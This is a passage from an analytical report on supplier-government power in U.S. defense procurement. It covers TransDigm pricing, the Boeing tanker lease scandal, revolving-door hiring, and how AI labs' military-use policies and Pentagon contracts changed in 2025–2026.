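The Pentagon can have power over Lockheed Martin and still be weak against TransDigm. Its direct contracts with TransDigm averaged about $227 million a year during the period covered by the second audit, equal to 6 percent of the company's 2018 sales. That share is far below Lockheed Martin's, though it would have put TransDigm in the top tenth of Samuels's sample of contractors.

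| | Major weapons program | TransDigm spare part |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's sales to the government | About 70 percent of the total at Lockheed Martin | About 6 percent of the total in direct sales |
| Size of contract | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Usually below $50,000 |
| What officials know about costs | Regular cost reports, which also go to Congress | Usually only past prices |
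| If officials reject the price | They can delay or cancel the program, or favor a rival next time | Aircraft may sit idle |

The most important difference is how long the government can do without the supplier. Officials can argue about a new bomber for years while the old ones keep flying, but they may have only days to find a valve. The Defense Logistics Agency has a program for copying parts, but a copy that takes two years doesn't help a helicopter that is grounded today. It would help with the next order if officials had started early enough.

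Knowing the costs is useful mainly to a buyer who has some alternative. TransDigm did give officials cost data for two parts in the 2021 audit, and the government still paid excess profits of 202 percent on one and 33 percent on the other. (The auditors later received more detailed figures, so the officials may not have known quite how bad the prices were.)

Officials also need to know which spare parts they already have, because a buyer with parts in stock can put off buying more. The Pentagon's 26 million parts for the F-35 fighter are worth around $31 billion, according to GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon can’t track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds* that the department has trouble keeping track of them. That report was not about prices, but an official who cannot tell whether a part is in stock will find it hard to refuse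 an expensive offer.

A ministry that can choose among several AI models of similar quality doesn't need to know what any of them costs to run, because the labs have to compete with one another. Once its classified systems depend on one model, the ministry is in much the same position as the official who needs a valve, because it doesn't know the costs and cannot switch quickly. When the Pentagon decided in 2026 to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, it allowed six months for the change. Getting several bids would not help if every bidder were a contractor reselling the same model, as with TransDigm's distributors. The ministry could protect itself by running a second lab's model on the same network and regularly giving it real work. This would cost more, but officials could then switch in days if the first lab raised its price.

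## The Boeing tanker lease: a supplier's influence over its customer

TransDigm could charge high prices because the government had no other supplier. Boeing had a capable European rival in the market for refueling aircraft, yet with help from inside the Air Force, it came close to leasing the service 100 tankers on terms very favorable to the company. The case is one of the best-documented American examples of buyer capture, and it bears on the prediction that suppliers invest in political influence.

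Most of the Air Force's tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight, dated from the 1950s and 1960s. In a news release, Boeing (2003) said about 40 percent of them were out of service at any time, and that a lease would deliver 100 new ones five years earlier than an ordinary purchase. Congress had already passed a law in January 2002 that let the Air Force lease up to 100 Boeing 767s for up to ten years each. Because the law named Boeing's plane, no other manufacturer could compete.

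### A lease that cost more than a purchase

The two sides and the White House budget office agreed on terms in May 2003. The Congressional Budget Office (2003), which analyzes spending for Congress, explained how the deal would work. A trust set up for the purpose would buy each tanker from Boeing for $131 million, in 2002 dollars, with borrowed money. The Air Force would pay the trust $126 million over six years and could then buy the plane for another $35 million. The $161 million total breaks down as follows:

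131 (plane) + 7.4 (interest during construction) + 22.6 (later interest) = 161

The Air Force would therefore have paid $30 million a plane for credit, at higher interest rates than the Treasury pays. Some of that $30 million only reflects paying later. After adjusting for the timing of payments, the budget office estimated that the lease would cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion more than a purchase, or 10 to 15 percent, while the Air Force estimated the difference at $150 million.

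The lease appealed to the Air Force because it required little money at the start. By the Air Force's accounting, the lease would have cost about $1.5 billion in the first five years, while buying the planes would have cost nearly $10 billion. The budget office rejected this accounting because the Air Force would control the trust, so the government would in effect be buying the planes and leasing them to itself.

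The price of the plane was also questionable. GAO reported that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, had estimated a reasonable price at $120.7 million. At that price, 100 planes would have cost about $1 billion less.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Boeing KC-767A Tanker Aircraft* (2004) explains how officials arrived at such a price. They had classified the tanker as a commercial product, although it had no commercial market, and this exempted Boeing from submitting cost data. TransDigm avoided the same requirement because its orders were small, but this deal was worth billions. The proposed contract was supposed to limit Boeing's earnings to 15 percent. However, it gave government auditors no right to check them, and Boeing's own auditor would not give a final accounting until after the last delivery in 2015.

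The Air Force had also written its requirements to fit a tanker that Boeing was already building for Italy. As a result, the first 100 planes would not have met the Air Force's own requirements for carrying cargo or evacuating the wounded.

### Druyun's parting gift

Darleen Druyun was the Air Force's top career purchasing official until she retired in November 2002. According to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006), she was responsible for dozens of Boeing contracts when she asked the company in 2000 to hire her daughter and future son-in-law. Boeing hired both. In 2002, while she was still responsible for its contracts, Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, recruited Druyun herself. She started at Boeing in January 2003.

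In April 2004 Druyun pleaded guilty to negotiating for the job while she oversaw the lease. She at first denied favoring Boeing. Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004) recounts that she confessed after failing a polygraph test that July and admitted altering a notebook she had given the government to support her story. She had agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate, as a "parting gift" to Boeing, and had given the company a European competitor's pricing data. She also admitted favoring Boeing in three other negotiations.

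Boeing fired Druyun and Sears in November 2003. Both pleaded guilty and went to prison, Druyun with a nine-month sentence (Jablonski, *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*, Air Force news service).

The government had already canceled the lease by June 2006, when Boeing agreed to a $615 million settlement. Boeing paid $565 million for civil claims and a $50 million criminal penalty, and the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute the company. The settlement also covered an unrelated case, in which Boeing had obtained more than 22,000 pages of documents from Lockheed Martin, some of them confidential, while the two were competing to launch rockets. It is therefore unclear how much of the $615 million was for hiring Druyun.

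### How much of this was capture

Carpenter and Moss complain that people often confuse capture with corruption. The convictions prove corruption, but Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture requires more. They wrote that standard for regulation, so applying it to a purchase takes some adjustment.

A reasonable definition of the public interest here is that the Air Force should get aircraft that meet its needs by the cheapest lawful route. Boeing and the Air Force could reply that speed mattered more, but the lease was faster only if Congress would not provide the money for a purchase early enough. The budget office expected that the government could finish paying for 100 purchased tankers by the end of 2011, the year the last leased ones were due.

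The record also shows a shift away from that interest and toward Boeing's. The lease cost more than a purchase, the price was probably too high, and the requirements matched Boeing's existing product. The Inspector General listed five legal provisions that the Air Force had not satisfied. The Air Force disputed most of these findings. Carpenter and Moss also require that decisions go the industry's way consistently or repeatedly. Druyun's three other negotiations help establish this, although all three involved the same official.

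The last requirement concerns Boeing's intent and its effect on the outcome. Boeing plainly wanted the lease, promoted it in public and hired the official in charge along with two of her relatives. It is less clear how much difference this made. Congress authorized the lease before Sears recruited Druyun, and she left the Air Force six months before the two sides agreed on final terms. *Statement of Deputy Attorney General Paul J. McNulty*, delivered to the Senate in 2006, describes her admissions as "insufficient to establish any direct or specific loss."

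Other officials continued to push for the lease after Druyun left. In June 2003 Kenneth Krieg, who ran the Pentagon's evaluation office, sent them a memo arguing that the lease made no economic sense and violated purchasing rules. Government Executive's *The Plane Truth* (2005) describes the angry emails that followed, in which senior officials tried to suppress damaging information. The lease would have given these officials new planes without large cuts to other programs, so they might have behaved the same way even if Boeing had never hired a government official.

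The Inspector General's staff later interviewed 88 people to determine who was responsible. Schmitz (2005) presented the results to the Senate in *Oral Testimony of the Honorable Joseph E. Schmitz*. The review blamed four senior Pentagon leaders for bypassing normal procedures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tanker Blame Game* (2005) defended them on the grounds that Congress had told them to lease Boeing tankers. If so, Boeing's influence over Congress may have mattered more than its influence over the Air Force. This is difficult to check because the published review concealed legislators' names and the full text of many emails. The review had at first also concealed some of Boeing's role, according to POGO's *Defense Inspector General Originally Hid Boeing Role in Scandal Report*.

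The case meets the first two requirements but only part of the third. Boeing corrupted one powerful official, but the Air Force might have proposed much the same deal anyway. This was weak capture at most, because the Air Force did need tankers and would have received them. Other parts of the government also limited the damage. Congress cut the lease to 20 planes in the fiscal 2004 defense act and allowed the Air Force to buy the other 80, according to the Congressional Research Service. The deputy defense secretary then paused the whole program when the hiring scandal broke.

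### Boeing wins the contract and loses $9.55 billion

The Air Force then held a competition, and in February 2008 it chose Northrop Grumman and EADS, the European parent of Airbus. It gave them an initial contract of $12.1 billion for 68 of a planned 179 tankers. Boeing protested to GAO, which found that the Air Force had not followed its own rules for comparing the bids. In July, Defense Secretary Robert Gates reopened the competition.

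Boeing won in 2011 by underbidding EADS. This time the contract capped the government's development costs for the plane, now called the KC-46, at about $4.9 billion, and Boeing had to pay anything above that. The Air Force had expected its first leased tankers in 2006. The first four KC-46s arrived in January 2019, according to *Air Force KC-46A Pegasus Tanker*, a Congressional Research Service report.

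In January 2026 Boeing reported another $565 million loss on the KC-46, which brought the total overrun to $9.55 billion, according to Everstine, in *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge*. Defense News (2026) put the total at more than $8 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Takes First KC-46 Charge Since 2024* puts the original program at 188 planes, including those for foreign customers, so the larger figure works out to about $51 million a plane. The problems have included fuel leaks, cracks and a faulty camera system for guiding the refueling boom.

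The Air Force still wants another 75 or so tankers, and it has decided to buy them from Boeing without a competition. Boeing intends to raise the price. Its chief executive told investors that the company wanted a fair contract and that "we can make money on that" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

| | 2003 lease | 2011 contract | Next batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival bidder | None | EADS | None |
| Price | Fixed, without cost data from Boeing | Fixed, with a cap on development | Still to be negotiated in January 2026 |
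| Who bears the extra cost | The government, if it had signed | Boeing | Probably the government |

Boeing was a huge and politically powerful company throughout. It got good terms when it had no rival and bad ones when it did, which suggests its connections mattered less than competition did, though they may have helped keep rivals out in 2002.

The next batch looks like hold-up, although if Boeing bid low in 2011 to charge more later, the plan has gone badly. To recover $9.55 billion on 75 planes, it would need a profit of about $127 million on each, almost the full price of a tanker in the 2003 deal. Boeing might recover some of the rest through decades of maintenance and spare parts.

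The government was committed to Boeing in other ways too, and a supplier that the government cannot drop has less to fear from being caught. The Air Force suspended three Boeing business units from new contracts for 20 months over the Lockheed documents. But McNulty told the Senate that the contracts affected by the two scandals were too important to national security to terminate.

### Does hiring officials buy influence or expertise?

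Druyun's move from the Pentagon to a contractor was ordinary, though it was unusual that she admitted what she had done. In *Defense Contracting* (2008), GAO matched personnel records with tax data and found that in 2006, 52 contractors employed 2,435 senior and purchasing officials who had left the Pentagon within roughly the previous five years. GAO estimated that at least 422 could have been working on contracts under their former agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen. GAO later found that 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 such people in 2019.

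These numbers show only an opportunity for influence. Former officials know how the military uses its equipment and how to write a bid that meets hundreds of pages of rules, so a company that hires them may build better products and waste less time. Post-employment rules also bar some officials from taking jobs with certain contractors or lobbying their old colleagues for a period.

One way to estimate what these connections are worth is to look at stock prices. In *The value of the revolving door* (2014), the economists Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser studied Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees from six administrations. They compared the share prices of companies linked to these people, around the day of each announcement, with the prices predicted from the wider market's movement. Prices rose more than predicted both when a company hired a former appointee and when one of its own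 people went to the Pentagon. The effect was larger for top jobs and for announcements investors had not expected, and the companies' close competitors showed no such gain.

Expertise doesn't easily explain the second result, because a company that sends an executive to the Pentagon loses that person's knowledge. Investors apparently expected the company to gain something from having a friendly official there. The benefit could have been innocent, such as dealing with someone who understood the company's products. Stock prices reflect only investors' expectations, so they can't show what the official later did.

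A better test is whether lobbyists lose revenue when they lose their contacts but keep their expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of legislation had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying partly for access. Expertise could still account for much of the revenue they kept.

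Researchers could test whether the same split applies to defense officials. If a new hire brought connections, the contractor should win less work from the hire's old office once former colleagues have left it. If the hire brought expertise, the contractor should also win work from other offices and have fewer overruns. A study that started on the day of the new job would miss favors like Druyun's, which would show up in the contracts an official handled before leaving.

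### Former officials and lobbyists at AI labs

AI labs have begun hiring from the same agencies. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until that February, was joining its board. It also hired Sasha Baker, a former acting under secretary of defense for policy, to lead its national security policy work. In August 2025 Anthropic announced an advisory council on national security and the public sector. Its members included two former senators, Roy Blunt and Jon Tester; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary who had earlier spent three decades at Boeing.

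Pfeffer and Salancik would have predicted appointments like these, but the appointments alone are weak evidence of buyer capture. Druyun's offense was discussing a job with Boeing while deciding what to pay it, and an official who joins a lab after leaving office may not have done anything similar. To find out, an investigator would need to know which of the lab's contracts or approvals the official handled, and when the official and the lab first discussed a job.

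These appointments may also give the customer influence over the lab. A director helps choose the chief executive and can question the lab's usage policy, so a retired general on the board may bring in the military's view of what a model is for. An advisory council has less power than a board because managers can ignore it. Neither kind of appointment guarantees good relations with the customer. The Pentagon decided to stop using Claude only months after Anthropic created its council.

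Lobbying spending is easier to track because American law requires companies to disclose it every quarter. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI $1 million, both records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the next three months, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, roughly double their combined total a year earlier (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic spent about $3.6 million over the half-year, more than in all of 2025.

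These sums are small by Washington's standards. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) named Microsoft, Meta and Google as the biggest spenders. Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as Anthropic.

The figures only partly fit the prediction that dependent suppliers invest more in political influence. Meta earns its money from advertising, yet it spends far more on lobbying than OpenAI or Anthropic. Company size doesn't explain the pattern either. Nvidia is much larger than OpenAI but spent only $1.25 million in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Lobbying spending probably depends more on a company's stake in new laws than on its sales to the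 government.

Anthropic disclosed that its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and met with members of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Companies do not have to disclose how much they spend on each issue, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money went toward winning contracts. But export controls and safety standards affect a lab's whole business, including the large part that does not involve government customers.

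## Google and OpenAI: how policies on military work changed

Google and OpenAI both used to forbid much of the military work they now do. They loosened their rules during the same years they began selling AI models to the Pentagon. The dates and the sums of money make it hard to attribute this change to dependence on Pentagon revenue, although it seems to match the last of the seven predictions, that a supplier's stated aims shift toward its customer's.

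### Google after Project Maven

In 2017 Google began using AI to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, under a program called Project Maven. The next year, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles. It promised not to build weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people." It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

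The pledge never covered all military work. Google kept selling ordinary cloud computing to the armed forces, and in 2022 it was one of four companies that won a shared Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The February 2024 copy of the principles in Design Principles FTW's *Google AI Principles* (2024) still referred to applications that Google would not pursue.

Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Its blog post on the change, *Responsible AI*, cited global competition and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development." Five months later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

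In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff AI tools for unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million a day by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

On April 27, 2026, Google amended its contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose," according to Tom's Hardware. The same day, more than 560 employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such a deal. News of the agreement came out within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

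In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

### OpenAI's shorter path

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. It said some national security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defenses against drones.

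The Pentagon awarded OpenAI its contract in June 2025, a month before the other three labs received theirs. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) emphasized administrative work, such as improving health care for military families, and said that every use had to follow its policies. An OpenAI official said those policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

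That contract did not cover classified networks. OpenAI told reporters in February 2026 that classified work would need a new or modified agreement, as Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). On February 27 the government broke with Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on military use, and OpenAI announced its own deal a few hours later.

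OpenAI gave its reasons the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It wrote that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries were adopting AI too. It also said it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs, and had asked officials to offer every lab the same terms. It listed three red lines, ruling out the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

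### The any-lawful-use clause

An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use an AI model for any legal purpose, without further limits set by the lab. Without such a clause, the lab's usage policy is usually part of the contract, and the lab can cut off a customer who violates the policy even if the customer broke no law. For example, if the policy forbids using the model to rank people by how likely they are to join a protest, an agency that used it that way would breach its contract. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the lab would have to show that the ranking was illegal before it could cut the agency off, and the agency's lawyers would probably have approved the ranking beforehand.

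Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the clause official policy in a memo to senior officials on January 9, 2026. He gave them 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wrote that the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026).

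Two other orders in the memo affect the balance of power between the Pentagon and the labs. Officials must be able to deploy a new model within 30 days of its public release, and must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing suppliers. A lab that wanted three months to test a model for military use would be at a disadvantage. Program managers must also build systems whose parts other companies can replace quickly, which would make the Pentagon less dependent on any one lab.

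By the end of April, xAI, OpenAI and Google had each agreed to let the Pentagon use their models in classified work for any lawful purpose. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. Some of the companies were still settling the details, and the Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

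Accepting the clause meant giving up more for some of the eight companies than for others. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle joined largely to provide the computers that models run on, and none of them had made a promise like Google's in 2018. Reflection had not publicly released a model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

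### What each contract allows

Warren also complained that the Pentagon had refused to show Congress the contracts, and asked whether the terms were the same for all eight companies. Only OpenAI has published part of its contract. Outsiders know about Google's terms mainly from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news site.

| Company | Permitted use | Limits on weapons and surveillance | Control of safety settings |
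|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Some, mostly tied to existing law and policy | OpenAI has "full discretion" |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | A statement of what the model should not do, with no veto for Google | Google adjusts them when the government asks |
| SpaceX (xAI), Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public |

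OpenAI's contract is looser than its red lines. The red line on weapons rules out directing autonomous weapons, but the contract rules out independently directing them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Warren noted that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

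OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published excerpt gives a date for the weapons directive, January 25, 2023, but none for the law, regulation and policy it mentions, so it is unclear from the excerpt which versions would apply.

OpenAI relies more on technical barriers. It runs the model only in the cloud, so nobody can install it on a drone, and it uses its own software to check for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances also oversee the work. These measures would make it hard to build the model into a weapon, but an officer could still use it to choose which building to bomb.

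It is also unclear what happens when the two halves of the agreement conflict. If the model refuses a lawful request, the Pentagon can cite its right to all lawful uses, and OpenAI can cite its discretion over safeguards. Google's terms avoid this conflict by favoring the government.

OpenAI's limits on surveillance became stronger after the deal. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics worried about data that agencies can legally buy, such as phone locations. On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that covered purchased data and barred intentional surveillance of Americans. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company had negotiated these terms after widespread criticism. The ban on intentional surveillance still doesn't protect Americans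 whose data an agency collects while looking for someone else.

Google's terms seem weaker. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that Gemini should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." But Google cannot block a use it objects to. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for such surveillance or weapons without human oversight.

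A simple reading of resource dependence theory predicts the opposite. Google had a much larger business outside government than OpenAI, so it should have found it easier to hold out for better terms. Timing may explain the difference. When OpenAI negotiated, the Pentagon had just decided to drop Anthropic and needed a replacement. By late April, the Pentagon had both xAI and OpenAI, so it would have lost much less if Google had refused.

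### Four hundred pages of contract papers

The Intercept sued for the labs' contracts and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described them that September. All four labs had agreed in 2025 to exchange information with the Pentagon. OpenAI's February 27 amendment also provided for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands, which run operations.

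These engineers could help OpenAI notice misuse. They could also come to see the work as the officers around them do, which is how Kwak's cultural capture would begin. The papers don't show which has happened.

The amendment includes a section called "System Oversight," but the Pentagon blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. That does not prove the two companies accepted less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified agreements.

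*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document that requested a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had removed it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company refused a term its customer wanted and kept the contract.

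Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the labs' supposed limits. The labs had agreed to build "autonomous systems" for the military months before they began talking about red lines. "Autonomous systems" is a broad term, though, and can cover both software that sorts supply orders and software that guides a missile.

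### Which came first, the policy or the money?

The table lists each company's policy change beside its first large AI contract. It spreads the contract's maximum value over two years, the period given in the public records.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped its earlier ban | February 2025 | January 2024 |
| First large Pentagon AI contract | July 2025 | June 2025 |
| Yearly ceiling | $100 million | $100 million |
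| Yearly company revenue | About $350 billion (Alphabet, 2024) | About $10 billion (rate in June 2025) |
| Ceiling as a share of revenue | 0.03 percent | 1 percent |
| Money committed at the award | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 |

The original contracts were due to last only about a year, which would double both shares. Even so, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $5.5 billion to $10 billion in the six months before the award. That increase was more than 20 times the contract's full value.

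A ceiling is also only the most the government may spend. By March 31, 2026, the recorded value of OpenAI's agreement had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov, a database of public contracts. That is about 0.02 percent of the company's 2025 revenue rate, well below the 0.1 percent of revenue that the median contractor in Samuels's sample got from the government. To reach the 5 percent that put a contractor in the top tenth, OpenAI would have needed $500 million a year from the government, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, $17.5 billion.

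These records may omit classified work, and neither company has said what its 2026 deal is worth. Google also has other defense business, including a $48 million cloud contract with the Defense Logistics Agency that The American Conservative mentions. But these sums would have to be many times larger for their loss to hurt either company.

Both companies therefore changed their policies before the money arrived, OpenAI by 17 months and Google by five. This rules out the simplest version of customer capture, in which a supplier comes to rely on a contract and then loosens its rules to keep it. The companies could still have had a financial motive, because a company seeking military contracts would also lift its ban first, since it cannot easily bid for work that its own policy forbids.

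The 2026 changes came in a different order. OpenAI already had a contract when it stopped requiring the Pentagon to follow its usage policies and began allowing all lawful purposes. The Pentagon had also asked for this in writing, in Hegseth's memo. There is no comparable record of officials asking OpenAI to drop its ban in 2024 or Google to drop its pledge in 2025. The 2026 changes are therefore much better evidence of the government's power, although the revenue at stake was still tiny.

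### Future contracts and competition

Both companies may have been thinking of much larger future contracts. In late 2024 the military's work with generative AI was mostly small projects and tests, but Fortune (2024) noted that the relationship could become huge. In August 2025 Google agreed to supply Gemini across the federal government at what GSA (2025), the government's purchasing agency, called "deeply discounted prices." This suggests that Google was not seeking immediate revenue and may have wanted officials to get used to its product.

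Hope of future sales does not fit easily into resource dependence theory, because one of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for compliance is that the supplier already receives something from the customer. If hoping for a contract counts as dependence, every company that wants to sell to the government depends on it, and the theory no longer distinguishes Lockheed from a startup that has never sold the government anything.

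Competition between the labs explains more of what happened in 2026. A lab that refuses the clause loses the contract, but the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, so refusing may not prevent the use the lab objects to. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on the day of the May agreements that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner." Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would also push Anthropic to give in. In August the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its unclassified tools (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), so its staff no longer had to rely on Gemini there.

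Emerson proposed that weak suppliers form a coalition. OpenAI said that several labs shared its red lines, and if those labs had jointly refused to sell without these limits, the Pentagon would have had few good models left. But the labs negotiated separately, and all except Anthropic reached agreements within about ten weeks. They came closest to acting together when OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer everyone the same terms, but this achieved little if the reports about Google's weaker terms are correct.

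Competition doesn't explain why the labs wanted such small contracts. They may have cared about future sales or the reputation that comes with military approval, and they may also have believed in the work.

### Belief, politics and staff

Google and OpenAI say they believe democracies need the best AI to defend themselves. Meta's license for its Llama models also prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defense agencies and their contractors. Meta gives these models away, so it had little revenue to gain from the change. A wider shift in opinion may therefore have moved all three companies.

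Belief better explains why a lab would sell to the military than why it would give up control over how the military uses its model. A lab could reasonably argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. OpenAI came close to this argument when it wrote that the way forward required close collaboration with "the democratic process." But the argument would justify accepting the clause without red lines, and OpenAI insisted on some.

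Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, rejected the companies' reasoning and resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She told The Intercept that the technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She thinks more AI in war does harm even when a democracy uses it lawfully.

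A desire for political favor may also have influenced these changes. Google dropped its pledge about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. But OpenAI had dropped its ban a year earlier, under Joe Biden, so pleasing the Trump administration cannot explain both changes. The motive is more plausible for the classified deal Google signed in 2026, two months after the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. By then, executives could see that refusing might have consequences beyond losing a contract.

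Staff resistance had also weakened by then. In 2018, about 4,000 signatures helped end a contract. In 2026, Google had roughly twice as many employees, but only about a seventh as many signed the first version of the letter to Pichai as in 2018, and the company went ahead. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. More staff left in the fall.

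Google's staff and the Pentagon were making conflicting demands on the company, and the staff had less influence in 2026, perhaps partly because protest had become riskier. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Weaker resistance explains how Google could change its policy without a crisis, but not why its managers wanted to.

### Mission drift or a change of mind

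Mission drift and an honest change of mind can lead a company to the same policy, but the process should differ. Managers who have changed their minds can say what persuaded them, and they should keep the new position even when it loses them business. In mission drift, each step seems small compared with the last, and the company loosens its limits whenever the customer pushes for it.

OpenAI's record shows some signs of drift. It first allowed military work but not weapons. In June 2025 one of its officials still described a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. Eight months later, the weapons limits it published for classified work covered only autonomous weapons. Google also narrowed its commitment, from a promise not to build weapons to a statement about human oversight that it cannot enforce.

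Both companies have also refused work or terms, which is harder to reconcile with drift. Google gave up its chance at the drone prize, which was worth far more than the Pentagon had committed to Google's AI contract. OpenAI limited its part in a drone contest to turning voice commands into digital instructions, and kept out of drone control and target selection. OpenAI says it also rejected the wording on refusal rates. It publicly told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, which a captured supplier would have little reason to do.

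The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Google and OpenAI made dated commitments and then changed them in the government's favor, and written proof of what officials wanted has been available since January 2026, but there is still no evidence that the government changed the companies' judgment and not just their contracts. Minutes of the meetings where managers discussed the bans would help, as would the drafts that Warren requested, because they would show which side proposed each change. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement runs until June 2027. If the Pentagon then asks for weaker safeguards while other labs offer them, OpenAI will have to choose between its red lines and the contract.

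## Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026: a lab that refused a contract term

In February 2026 Anthropic had to choose between its red lines and its business with the Pentagon, and it kept the red lines. The government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and from any business that worked for the military. The dispute is unusually well documented because the government put its file on Anthropic, including months of emails between the two sides, on a public court docket.

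### From security clearance to ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship grew. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a top secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified work. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security customers. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

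Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lethal autonomous warfare would include a system that identifies a target, decides that it meets the rules for an attack and fires, all without human involvement.

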